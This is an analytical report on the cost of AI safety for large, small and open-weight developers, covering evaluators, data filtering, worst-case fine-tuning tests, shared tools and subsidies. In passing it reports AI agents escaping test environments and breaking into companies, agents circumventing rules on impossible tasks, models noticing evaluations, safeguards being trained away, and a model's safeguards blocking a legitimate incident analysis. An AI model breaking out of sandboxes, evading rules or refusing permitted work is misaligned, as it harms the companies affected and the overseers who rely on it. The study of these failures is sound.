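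Outside evaluators add labour costs that automation has not yet removed. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations to examine its models and safeguards from within the company. One of them, Apollo Research, will send six people for four months, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. At the $3,000 a day that The Future Society assumed for an outside evaluator, their work would cost about $1.6 million. thezvi argues that the agreements still fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised, so keeping that promise could cost more.

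### The safety tax as a curve

A safety tax function shows how much safety work a technology needs at each level of capability. Some problems have a lasting solution. Once engineers had codes that corrected errors in a noisy signal, they could keep using them at little extra cost. Other problems, such as computer security, keep returning because each advance gives attackers new targets. AI safety could combine the two, with an expensive period of research followed by a smaller permanent cost.

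Let C be the total a developer has invested in capability and S the total it must have invested in safety to keep the risk acceptable. The tax is

T = S / C

If S grows in proportion to C^γ around a given level of C, then the tax T grows in proportion to C^(γ − 1). T peaks where γ falls from above one to below it. Such a peak cannot occur in Jensen and colleagues' model, because the corresponding exponent is constant. In practice, γ might fall because researchers find a general solution to a problem they had been treating case by case.

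The following figures are invented to show such a peak.

| Total invested in capability | Total safety investment needed | Safety tax |
|---|---|---|
| $10m | $0.2m | 2% |
| $100m | $10m | 10% |
| $1,000m | $150m | 15% |
| $10,000m | $500m | 5% |

The tax falls by two-thirds between the last two rows, although total safety investment more than triples. A falling tax would be good news for a developer whose budget grows that quickly, but it wouldn't mean that safety had become cheap.

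Safety costs at each release also depend on how much risk a company accepts. A company that waits 90 days before using a new model to develop its successor has higher safety costs than one that waits 14 days, even if their models are identical. A company that does too little safety work can also appear to have passed its peak in costs, until an incident reveals how much work it left undone.

The events of 2026 suggest that safety costs and delays were rising at the leading developers. They don't show whether safety took up a growing share of spending, because OpenAI and Anthropic also spent heavily on capability and their accounts don't report what share went to safety.

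### What a follower inherits

A developer that reaches the same capability later usually pays less for training, because chips and methods have improved. This can raise its safety tax. Suppose a follower spends $100 million to match the model that cost the leader $1 billion in the table. If the safety work still costs $150 million, the follower must spend more on safety than on capability. To match the leader's 15% tax, it would have to do the same work for $15 million. Safety work must therefore get cheaper as quickly as training does to keep the follower's tax at the leader's level.

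The follower can get some of this saving from published research. Anthropic has released the code for its automated researchers, which Chen and colleagues tested mainly on models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, a size that a small developer might train. At about $1,200 per search, by the estimate above, a small developer could afford to look for remedies to several known problems, but it would still have to check that they worked on its own model.

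Lessons from failures may cost even less. After the break-ins, Anthropic asked its testing partners to check before each evaluation that the model has no unintended internet access and that the task is solvable, since an agent given an impossible task may look for a way around the rules. A small developer can copy these practices with a few hours' work.

But it can learn only from failures that other companies disclose. KTVU reported that Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test in May 2026, and that Google disclosed this in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. By then OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed break-ins by their own models. If Google had disclosed its case earlier, some of them might have checked their test environments sooner.

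Each developer has to bear other costs itself. Anthropic's 18,000 repairs don't fix another company's software. Monitoring also uses compute every time it runs, and somebody has to respond to the alarms. OpenAI expects its staff to pause a suspicious activity if they cannot rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes, a standard that is hard for a company with twenty employees to meet.

A follower may also face a smaller step up in safety costs than the leader did. By the time it builds a model that can hack as well as Astra, software companies may have used stronger models to fix the flaws that its model could find. Criminals may also have an equally good model from somewhere else, and if they do, strict limits on the follower's customers would prevent little harm. These changes reduce the need for safeguards against misuse, but they reduce the cost of containing the developer's own agents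 much less. An agent that escapes from a badly configured test can still damage a company that hasn't updated its software.

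## Open-weight developers: costs avoided and costs added

A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot take them back. A closed developer that finds a flaw after release can adjust its classifiers or withdraw the model. An open-weight developer can publish a corrected version, but the old copies keep working on other people's machines. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that users can also bypass the built-in safeguards by training the model further.

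The developer therefore has to do its safety work before release. It can filter the training data, make safeguards harder to remove, and test what the model can do after someone retrains it to cause harm. It doesn't pay to check messages on copies that others run, and it has less reason to guard finished weights it is about to release.

### Who pays after release

Hosts take over the running cost of safety. Any company with servers can offer an open-weight model to customers, so hosts range from Amazon and Microsoft to specialists such as Together AI and Fireworks. Competition among them pushes prices towards the cost of computing, according to *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a policy paper from the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank. This leaves hosts little profit to spend on classifiers.

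The cost of running a separate classifier depends on the size of the model it checks. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). A classifier with 4 billion parameters would add about 4% to a host's computing for that model. It would add about 15% for Alibaba's much smaller Qwen3.8-27B, if that model uses all its parameters for each token. A rival host that skipped the check could charge correspondingly less.

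Hosts also duplicate each other's fixed costs. If 20 hosts each spent the $0.5 million a year assumed earlier for a simple classifier, together they would spend $10 million a year on work that a closed developer does once. Many hosts can choose whether to run safeguards, because 81% of Chinese models and 29% of American ones, among releases above 20 billion parameters, carry Apache 2.0 or MIT licences, which don't require them.

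Even if every host filtered its traffic, a determined attacker could run the model privately. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that Hugging Face already carries thousands of versions of advanced open-weight models whose safeguards users have deliberately removed.

Safeguards trained into a model still protect customers who run it unmodified, and some developers invest more in them than others. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested models with common jailbreaks in 2025, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. In CAISI's tests of agent hijacking, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted attacks at least as well as every DeepSeek model. A developer can therefore publish weights without having weak default safeguards.

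### Filtering the training data

An attacker can't recover knowledge of how to make a biological weapon from a model that never learned it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025), a paper from AISI, the University of Oxford and the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, tested this idea by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without material related to biological threats.

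Their filter resembles Anthropic's cascade of classifiers. A program first searches each document for keywords from a list. About 92% of the documents pass, and a small classifier checks the rest. The team trained the classifier on 198,184 documents, some labelled by experts and others by a language model. The strictest version has no classifier and discards every document that the keyword search flags.

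The classifier used an estimated 0.83% as much compute as training the model. This is the best available figure for the cost, but it understates the machine time. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, or 2,880 chip-hours, which comes to about $8,600 at the $3 an hour assumed earlier. Training one model on 550 billion tokens takes about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, by a standard approximation (six operations per parameter per token). At 400 trillion operations a second per chip, that is about 16,000 chip-hours, so filtering would take 18% as much chip time as training. This share is probably so much higher than 0.83% because the keyword search doesn't use these chips at all and a small classifier uses them inefficiently. A developer could save money by running the search on cheaper machines.

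Filtering favours developers of large models because the compute it needs grows only with the amount of text, while training compute also grows with the number of parameters. With the same text, filtering's share of compute would fall to about 0.08% for a model ten times larger and rise to about 8% for one ten times smaller. However, a developer can use a filtered dataset for any number of models, and O'Brien and colleagues have published their data and code. A small developer that can use their dataset as it is pays almost nothing for filtering, but one that wants to remove knowledge of another danger needs new keywords and labelled examples.

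The filtered models resisted hostile fine-tuning for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens. Safeguards added after training had typically failed within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities, though filtering might remove knowledge that a company's biologist customers want.

These results come from small models that the team did not try to make competitive. The attack also used only 300 million tokens, about 1/1,800 of the text used to train each model. A more serious weakness is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information it is given, for example through a search tool, so filtering offers less protection when a model can browse the web.

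To deal with this weakness, O'Brien and colleagues combined filtering with circuit breaking, extra training that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material. The two methods complemented each other, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the missing information. Circuit breaking is also a per-release cost, because the developer has to repeat the training for each new model.

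Data filtering gave OpenAI less encouraging results with gpt-oss. OpenAI saved on development by reusing filters built for GPT-4o, and it roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way, and found that the two did about equally well on biology. This doesn't contradict the EleutherAI result, because halving a subject's data is a much weaker measure than removing it. It does show that a developer has to test the finished model to know whether its filter worked.

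### Testing the model after hostile fine-tuning

An ordinary safety test of an open-weight model measures the released version, which may refuse every dangerous request while an altered copy answers them all. Wallace and colleagues therefore tried to find out how dangerous gpt-oss could become if someone altered it. They assumed an attacker who had good engineers, specialist data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch.

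OpenAI first trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing requests. Refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. OpenAI then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another to be as capable as possible in hacking. It trained the biology version to research questions on the web and used specialist material, some of which it had developed earlier with outside experts. The hacking version was trained on security competitions.

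OpenAI compared the results with o3, a closed model that it had already judged to be below the "High" risk level in its safety framework. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered gpt-oss did slightly better than o3 on one and worse on the others. On four tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing. It was weaker than o3 at hacking. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group reviewed the results and concluded that even the altered model did not reach the High level in either field. OpenAI then released gpt-oss.

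The decision also relied on a comparison with models that anyone could already download. On most biology tests, another open-weight model scored about as well as gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain those other models for harmful uses, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. However, small increases can add up under this reasoning. If each of ten successive releases scored three points above the best open model before it, the last would score 30 points above the starting level, even though each increase had looked marginal.

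OpenAI did not publish the cost of these tests. It had advantages that a small developer lacks, including one of the industry's best training systems, o3 to generate practice problems, and data left over from building its research tools. A small developer would have to buy or build substitutes, and weaker tests might make the model look safer than it is.

Some small developers may need much less testing, because an attacker with $1 million will normally start with the best model available. If a small developer's model is still far behind existing open models after moderate retraining, more expensive retraining is unlikely to change the decision to release it. The developer still needs the full test if its model is close to the best open models or unusually strong in a dangerous speciality.

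### Openness and size

To separate the effects of openness and size, suppose the two hypothetical laboratories from the first section publish the weights of every model they release. Each spends an extra $1 million per release on worst-case testing, the bottom of the range OpenAI assumed for an attacker's budget. Each serves its own customers as before, and copies run by others bring it no costs or revenue.

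| | Closed weights | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Small laboratory | $6.4m (32% of revenue) | $7.4m (37%) |
| Large laboratory | $415m (2.1%) | $425m (2.1%) |

Releasing weights openly raises the small laboratory's safety costs by an amount equal to 5% of its revenue and barely affects the large laboratory's. Nearly all of the difference between the two laboratories comes from size. The small laboratory could offset some of the extra cost by spending less on protecting its weights.

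The table leaves out the avoided running costs because traffic served by other hosts brings in no revenue either. If half of the small laboratory's customers moved to cheaper hosts, it would save $0.2 million on classifiers and lose $10 million in sales. Safety costs would then equal 72% of its revenue. For the large laboratory, losing half its customers would raise the share only to 2.3%.

Several open-weight developers are large companies. Mistral, a French company that sells AI based on open weights, recently raised €3 billion at a valuation of €21 billion, according to the Spanish technology site Xataka. A $1 million test would cost it about 0.03% of the money raised. Such companies can afford testing, but, as Transformer notes, developers decide whether to release a model solely on their own judgement, with no shared standards. DeepSeek's F and Z.ai's D− for their safety frameworks suggest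 that some well-known open-weight developers have done little safety work, or at least published little.

### The July letter

The dispute over open weights intensified in July 2026, when Kimi K3 nearly matched the performance of the best American models. US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On July 24, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and others published a letter urging Washington to avoid premature restrictions. More than 270 organisations had signed it by August 3.

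The letter's signatories argue that a startup or university can save money by adapting an open model instead of training its own or paying frontier prices for every task. EconoTimes notes that the letter does not report actual savings. The signatories also concede that developers may have limited oversight once the weights are released, and that later versions can be hard to identify.

Anthropic did not sign the Nvidia CEO's letter. Its chief executive wrote in *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". But he rejected the letter's claims that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, according to The Indian Express article *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models but still won't sign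 Nvidia CEO's letter*. He fears that a capable model could help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while building a defence would take years.

Researchers use open-weight models to develop safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues released their models for that purpose, and Anthropic's automated researchers tested their remedies on small open-weight models. But the resulting safeguards are often easier to enforce on a closed model, because a user with the weights can switch off a probe or a classifier.

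Both sides also have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Microsoft hosts open models, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) complains that self-interest on all sides has kept the debate shallow.

### The argument that certification excludes open models

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed slowing the pace at which AI companies improve their models. Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then seek a wider agreement. Xataka reports that the plan also includes capability checkpoints, at which a sufficiently capable model would need a certificate that it has particular alignment properties.

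Xataka, drawing on an analysis by the technology outlet VentureBeat, objects that a closed laboratory can easily meet almost all of these demands and an open one cannot. The part about certification runs as follows:

1. A model above a certain capability needs a certificate of its alignment before release.
2. A developer can certify a model only if it controls every copy, since anyone else with a copy could remove the safeguards.
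3. An open-weight developer does not control every copy.
4. Certification therefore excludes open-weight models above that capability.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and nobody disputes that open developers lack control over copies of their models. The argument therefore depends on whether a certificate requires that control, which depends on what the certificate covers.

An open developer could obtain a certificate that covers the model exactly as released, but it would provide little assurance about altered copies. A certificate could instead cover the worst version that anyone could plausibly make from the model. OpenAI's internal review of gpt-oss was close to this second kind of assessment, and gpt-oss passed. OpenAI did not need to control copies of the model because the test assumed that an attacker already had one.

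The argument succeeds if the certificate must cover the behaviour of every copy in use. Amodei's checkpoints, as Xataka describes them, concern alignment, which is harder to guarantee after release than a lack of ability. A developer can show that its model lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon even after retraining, but it can hardly show that nobody could retrain an honest model to deceive people. Any law that requires lasting alignment from a highly capable model would therefore exclude open weights, unless researchers find safeguards that are much harder to remove.

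A closed developer's control over its model is also less secure than the argument assumes. At current levels of weight security, a capable state might be able to steal most laboratories' models, and a certificate that depends on control would lose its value after a theft.

Other parts of the plan, such as giving evaluators desks and computers, are as easy for an open-weight developer as for a closed one. A small developer of either kind would struggle to pay for them, however. The six-person, four-month placement priced earlier at $1.6 million would cost the small laboratory 8% of its revenue.

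Xataka raises a separate concern about who sets the rules. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) explains that Amodei's plan would need an antitrust exemption so that competing American laboratories could agree on limits. A company such as Mistral could have no say in those limits and still have to follow them. That would be unfair even if the resulting tests were sensible. Including smaller and open-weight developers in the talks would address this more directly than exempting them from the tests.

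### Testing at release and lighter rules for followers

Shepard and Eastland reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that Amodei called in July for mandatory pre-release testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Such testing would cover what a model can do at release, so an open developer could comply without tracking copies of its model. A closed developer might face further duties after release, such as monitoring its customers, that an open developer could not perform.

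Amodei also argues that lighter rules for weaker models help challengers. Fortune (2026) quotes him saying that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow frontier companies while giving smaller competitors an advantage. In an August post archived by The Code, he said that Anthropic favours more rigorous government tests for frontier models than for weaker ones, and would limit the pace of only the very best models.

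How much this exemption helps a developer behind the frontier depends on how the law defines the frontier. If the law requires the strictest tests only for the few most capable models, the developer stays exempt as long as it trails them, however capable its own model becomes. If the law requires the tests for every model with a certain level of hacking ability, the exemption ends when the developer's model reaches that level.

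AISI finds that the best open Chinese models trail the best closed models on hacking tasks by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months in 2025. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so an open model with similar hacking ability might appear between January and April 2027. A relative rule would let its developer publish it without the tests that Astra needed, while an absolute rule might prevent its release. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that there is less reason to worry about open models seizing control, because if the closed models are aligned, they would have about six months to warn people and prepare.

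### When a higher cost is fair

An open-weight developer may have to pay more for safety simply because its mistakes last longer. In his July post for Anthropic, Amodei stressed that guardrails and monitoring are very difficult to apply to open models and that nobody can withdraw the weights. A simple calculation shows how this affects the value of testing. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that causes $10 million of harm a month. A closed developer finds and fixes it after one month, while copies of an open model stay in use for two years. The expected harm is

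closed: 0.05 × $10m × 1 = $0.5m

open: 0.05 × $10m × 24 = $12m

In this invented example, a test that catches half of such flaws before release would be worth up to $250,000 for the closed model and $6 million for the open one, so equal spending on tests is not necessarily fair. If the law required less testing of the open developer to equalise the two developers' costs, the public would suffer the extra harm.

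The same reasoning justifies spending much less on a model that can't do serious harm. If the potential harm is $10,000 a month instead of $10 million, the test is worth at most $6,000, even for an open model. A rule requiring a $1 million test would then burden the developer with little benefit.

Open release also has benefits that the developer can't charge for, and a fair comparison should count them. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face tried to use a commercial model to help analyse the attack, but the model's safeguards blocked its requests. It completed the analysis on its own servers with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. If society makes open developers pay to prevent harm to others, it also has some reason to subsidise the help they give to others.

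### Tested open models in exchange for legal protection

The Manhattan Institute proposes a trade that would put more of the cost on the largest laboratories. American laboratories want a safe harbour from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats. Under the proposal, any laboratory that used the safe harbour would have to release capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, after those versions passed independent risk evaluations.

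A startup that builds on a large laboratory's open-weight model would inherit safety work that the laboratory had paid for. The evaluations would still add a cost to each release, but that cost would be negligible for a company with $20 billion in revenue.

The released models would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish, without giving away the laboratory's most valuable secrets. The institute believes that some models qualify but admits that the range is narrow. If Chinese open models are about six months behind, an American model must be released less than six months after the frontier reaches its level to compete. If the independent evaluators consider that level too dangerous to publish for eight months, no model qualifies. The range narrows as Chinese models catch up and as frontier models grow more dangerous.

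In *An open letter to Dario*, Gold (2026) suggests slowing AI development with a much stricter rule, under which a company would have to publish the weights of every model it offers to the public. Every company that sells access to its models would then have the costs of an open-weight developer. Companies could also no longer sell a dangerous model behind classifiers, and would have to either keep it for internal use or publish it for anyone to alter.

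The Manhattan Institute's trade avoids that problem because the evaluation comes before the release, but it could hurt small developers that train their own open models. They would have to compete with free models from OpenAI or Google that came with an independent evaluation, and customers might expect the same from them.

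## Sharing the fixed cost: common tools, outside testers and subsidies

A small developer rarely has to pay for a whole safety programme alone. It can use tools that others give away, build on a model that another company has already tested, hire a specialist who serves many clients, or have a public body do the testing. Each option still leaves the developer with some work, which limits its savings.

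### Free tools

In May 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute made Inspect, the test software that METR now uses, free to download. Inspect runs an evaluation, records each step and scores the result. A companion collection holds more than 200 ready-made evaluations, according to the institute's June 2026 announcement, *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. Apollo Research, a nonprofit tester that Brundage and colleagues estimate has about 15 to 20 staff, tried Inspect for three months and then abandoned its own software. It said Inspect had "features which would take us months to build ourselves". A startup of that size could save a similar amount of work.

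Inspect includes sandboxes, which isolate a model from other systems, but users have to run them on their own machines. Users also need a way to control and audit calls to model suppliers, and computers to host any model they run themselves. The institute found that every serious testing team was building this infrastructure from scratch, so it has begun to publish its own methods and code. Isolation is hard even for large developers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and OpenAI has far more security engineers than a startup. A small developer might download a hacking evaluation in minutes and then spend weeks building somewhere safe to run it.

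Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, tests how a model tends to behave. An "auditor" model acts out invented situations with the model under test, and a "judge" model scores the transcripts for deception, sycophancy and help with harmful requests. Anthropic has used it on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK institute uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. The software is free, but a small developer has to pay to run all three models, and will often have to rent the auditor and the judge from a larger company. Someone also has to read the worrying transcripts. An add-on called Dish makes the test more realistic by using a product's real instructions and scaffold, but the developer has to connect them.

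Open guard models are ready-made classifiers that anyone can download, such as the one OpenAI gives away. They save a developer much of the fixed cost of a classifier but none of the running cost. Kakao, a large South Korean internet company but a small AI developer compared with OpenAI or Google, developed several guard models and uses them to check its chatbots' replies in real time. A startup that downloads a guard model still has to decide what its service should block, set the threshold for blocking, and deal with customers whose harmless requests the model blocks.

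### Building on a tested model

The largest saving may come from fine-tuning an existing model instead of training a new one. In July 2026, Kakao released two small open-weight models and later published their safety scores. A startup that fine-tunes one of them inherits its safety training and some evidence of how well that training works. But the evidence applies to the model Kakao tested, and fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when nobody intends it to.

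The startup can check this by sending the same harmful requests to the original model and to its own version. Suppose the original answers 5 of 500 requests that it should refuse and the fine-tuned version answers 15. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance. With only 100 requests, the same rates would give one bad answer and three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The computing would cost little, but reading all 1,000 answers at a minute each would take about 17 hours. The startup also needs requests that suit its product, since a medical chatbot, for example, can fail in ways that a general test doesn't cover.

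A company can lose government support by reusing another developer's work. In January 2026, South Korea's science ministry eliminated Naver Cloud from a contest for subsidised national AI models. *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (Inven Global, 2026) reports that the company failed the contest's "sovereignty" requirement because it used another developer's weights in its encoder, the component that turns inputs such as images into numbers. An encoder carries little of a model's safety training, so Naver Cloud probably saved little safety work by reusing one. If the ministry applied the same rule to whole models, every contestant would have to do all its safety training itself.

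### Specialists and public testers

A specialist can spread the cost of expertise over many clients. At The Future Society's rate of $3,000 a day, a small developer would pay $180,000 a year for 20 days of testing in each of three risk areas. Employing two specialists in each area would cost about €2.5 million.

Specialists also sell or donate help with compliance, as SaferAI did with G42's safety framework. G42 still has to do what the framework promises. Similarly, a tester can report that a model completed 30% of a set of hacking tasks, but the developer must decide whether the model is too dangerous to release and, if so, fix it.

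A small developer that can pay for outside testing may still not find a tester. Brundage and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic have lasting relationships with outside evaluators, while Meta, Mistral and xAI have used them less consistently. There are few evaluators, and they choose their work partly by how risky a system is and how much they expect to learn from it. An ordinary model a year behind the frontier ranks low on both criteria.

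Government testers have worked with some smaller developers. South Korea's first official safety evaluation of a locally developed model, in December 2025, covered Kakao's Kanana Essence 1.5. The model scored higher than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025), though both of those dated from 2024. Edaily reports that the science ministry ran the test with the country's AI safety institute and TTA, a telecommunications association. General test suites may be of little use to a voice AI company such as ElevenLabs, which began a partnership with the UK AI Security Institute in February 2026 to study the security and social effects of synthetic speech.

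These cases are rare. South Korea's ministry said in August 2026 that governments had published "very few" evaluations of commercial models, according to Money Today (2026). An official test of one model also doesn't cover the next release. Kakao tested its July models on its own evaluation platform, although it used a benchmark it shares with others (The Asia Business Daily, *Kakao's Lightweight AI Model 'Kanana-2' Outperforms Google and Alibaba in Safety Evaluation*).

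### What thirty developers would save

The companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, recognise the advantages of sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure. An invented case shows how far those advantages go. An evaluation suite costs $3 million to build, and each developer spends another $150,000 connecting it to its own models and training staff to use it. If n developers share the suite equally, each pays

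$3,000,000 / n + $150,000

| Developers sharing | Share of the suite | Integration | Total for each | Share of $20m revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,000,000 | $150,000 | $3,150,000 | 15.8% |
| 30 | $100,000 | $150,000 | $250,000 | 1.3% |
| 300 | $10,000 | $150,000 | $160,000 | 0.8% |

The first thirty members save nearly $3 million each. Adding another 270 would save each of them only $90,000 more, because integration already makes up most of the bill. A $160,000 bill is still 16% of revenue for a startup with $1 million in revenue, so sharing reduces the fixed cost, but what remains can still be heavy for the smallest firms.

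Dividing the $3 million by revenue instead of equally would lower small members' costs somewhat. If one of the thirty members earned $20 billion and the others $20 million each, the large member would pay about $2.9 million and each small member about $2,900. A small member's total cost would fall from $250,000 to about $153,000. The group would have to make the suite easier to install or lend its members engineers to lower that total further.

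Developers may also have to repeat the integration work, because shared tools change. *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports that Anthropic added 70 scenarios three months after launching Petri, along with measures to stop models from noticing that they are in a test. The third version split the auditor and the model under test into separate components. Users who had adapted the old version might have to adapt the new one too.

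### What sharing can damage

If thirty developers use one suite, they all miss the flaws it misses. Suppose all thirty models have the same dangerous flaw and each suite has a 10% chance of missing it. With one shared suite, there is a 10% chance that nobody finds the flaw. If the developers instead split into three groups of ten, each with its own suite, and the suites failed independently, the chance that all three missed the flaw would be 0.1%, and any group that found it could warn the others. Each developer's share of the cost of a suite would rise from $100,000 to $300,000.

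But supposedly separate test suites may share the same faults. Petri runs on Inspect, as The Decoder notes, and METR and Apollo Research use Inspect too. A fault in how Inspect records a model's actions could therefore affect tests that otherwise have little in common. When METR moved to Inspect, it found that the choice of software can affect results.

A developer that uses a competitor's tools depends on the competitor to maintain them and has to trust its definition of bad behaviour. Anthropic has reduced this problem by handing Petri to Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit, so that other companies will see Petri's results as neutral. Anybody can inspect or copy open-source code, but a small developer may not have the staff to keep its own version up to date.

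Kakao has a related conflict of interest. It developed AssurAI, a Korean-language safety test, with TTA and the university KAIST, according to Open Source For You's *Kanana-2 Outscores Gemma And Qwen On AI Safety*. Kakao then reported that its models ranked first on AssurAI. The smaller one scored 0.70, just ahead of Google's Gemma at 0.68. There is no sign that Kakao trained its models on the test, but a company that helps write a test knows better than its competitors which answers score well.

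Sharing also makes it harder to keep test questions out of training data. If each of thirty developers had a 2% chance a year of letting the questions reach the open web, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 45%. Brundage and colleagues suggest adding "canary" data, distinctive text that would suggest a model had trained on the test if it appeared in the model's output. They also want companies to promise not to keep the questions or train on them. In biology the questions and answers may themselves be dangerous, so sharing them widely is risky even if no model learns them. An outside tester could keep them private and run the test itself, but each developer would have to wait its turn.

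### Paying for small firms out of fees

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a US regulator, modelled on aircraft certification, whose approval developers would need before training the most compute-intensive models and again before releasing them. The regulator could charge developers fees and use some of the money to subsidise small firms and new entrants. Similar fees supplied $2.4 billion of the $4.6 billion that the US Food and Drug Administration budgeted for the safety of medical products in 2024.

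If the large laboratory in the earlier examples paid a fee of 0.05% of its $20 billion revenue, the $10 million raised would cover the $250,000 cost of the shared suite for each of 40 developers. Brundage and colleagues also list industry levies and pools run by regulators among the ways to pay auditors. An auditor paid in these ways would depend less on the company it examines, which might otherwise hire a more lenient one. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular method yet, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

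*Certified Safe* treats the burden on small firms as easy to relieve, partly because few of them would train models above the threshold. But it also cites a forecast that the cost of matching a threshold model's capabilities would fall from over $150 million to $1 million by 2028 and to below $100,000 before 2030. The regulator could lower the threshold to keep covering such models, but many more small firms would then need help. Otherwise, some dangerous models would escape review.

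A subsidy also can't give a small firm experience with the regulator. According to *Certified Safe*, firms that apply frequently are likely to get faster decisions and need less evidence. The paper also suggests that the regulator could obtain automated evaluations from developers it trusts. That would save public money, but small firms might then have to pass tests written by their largest competitors.

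### When a subsidy makes a race more dangerous

Governments also subsidise computing for reasons that have little to do with safety. In August 2026, South Korea promised 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips to Upstage, SK Telecom and LG AI Research, the three teams left in its national AI model contest (The Asia Business Daily, *Government*, 2026). In the first round, one set of benchmarks covered reliability and safety along with mathematics, reasoning and understanding long texts, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026).

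The model by Jensen and colleagues shows how cheap computing could make everyone less safe. Several developers race to build an advanced system. They all choose at the same time how much computing to buy, at a price r per unit, and how to divide it between performance and safety. Developer i's chance of winning is its share of everyone's performance:

qᵢ = pᵢ / (p₁ + … + pₙ)

The winner gets a prize worth 1 and the others get nothing. If there is a disaster, nobody gets the prize and each developer loses d. In the basic version, any developer can cause the disaster. If sᵢ is the odds that developer i does not, the chance of avoiding disaster altogether is

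σ = s₁/(1 + s₁) × … × sₙ/(1 + sₙ)

Each developer then chooses its spending to maximise

σ × qᵢ − (1 − σ) × d − r × (computing bought)

Developer i's odds of staying safe, sᵢ, depend on θ, the exponent from the first section that links safety to performance. If θ is 1, a developer that doubles performance without buying more safety computing halves its odds of staying safe.

Jensen and colleagues then modelled giving one of two developers its computing at half price. In their example, one developer got twice as much performance as the other from the same computing. Subsidising the weaker developer was better for total safety than subsidising the stronger one when θ was low, but worse when θ was high enough. At the highest values of θ, no subsidy was best. In another version of the model, where only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the stronger developer is safer whenever θ is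 above −1, which includes every case in which better performance makes safety harder.

The reason is competitive pressure. Suppose the leader's performance is 2 and the follower's is 1, so the leader has a 67% chance of winning. If the follower can buy computing at half price, it gets twice as much for the same money. If performance grows with the square root of computing, the follower's performance rises to 1.41 and the leader's chance falls to 59%. The leader can recover some of this loss by moving computing from safety to performance. A very large subsidy to one developer has the opposite effect, because it creates something close to a monopoly. Rivals can no longer compete, so the subsidized developer can be careful without being overtaken.

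### A small firm far behind the frontier

The model doesn't show whether to subsidise a small firm far behind the leaders. Suppose two leaders each have a performance of 1 and a small firm has 0.01. Half-price computing raises the small firm's performance to 0.014, which lowers each leader's chance of winning from 49.75% to 49.65%. A drop that small is unlikely to make either leader cut its safety spending. South Korea's contestants may be in a similar position, since Money Today (2026) reports that the ministry sees a significant gap between them and the frontier. Some small firms, such as one that sells transcription software to hospitals, may not be in this race at all.

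The model also leaves out the costs that small firms complain about, because a developer can buy as little safety computing as it likes and has no minimum programme to pay for. Developers also cannot enter or leave the race, although critics fear that safety costs will drive small firms out. Jensen and colleagues solved the model numerically for selected values, so they describe their results as robust observations, not strict mathematical results.

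In the basic version, a disaster at any developer counts equally, which is one reason to help small firms with safety. If two leaders each have a 95% chance of avoiding disaster and a small firm has an 80% chance, the chance that all three avoid it is 72%. Raising the small firm's chance to 95% would increase that to 86%. But counting disasters equally probably exaggerates the danger from a firm whose model is too weak to cause a catastrophe.

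### Support tied to a safety audit

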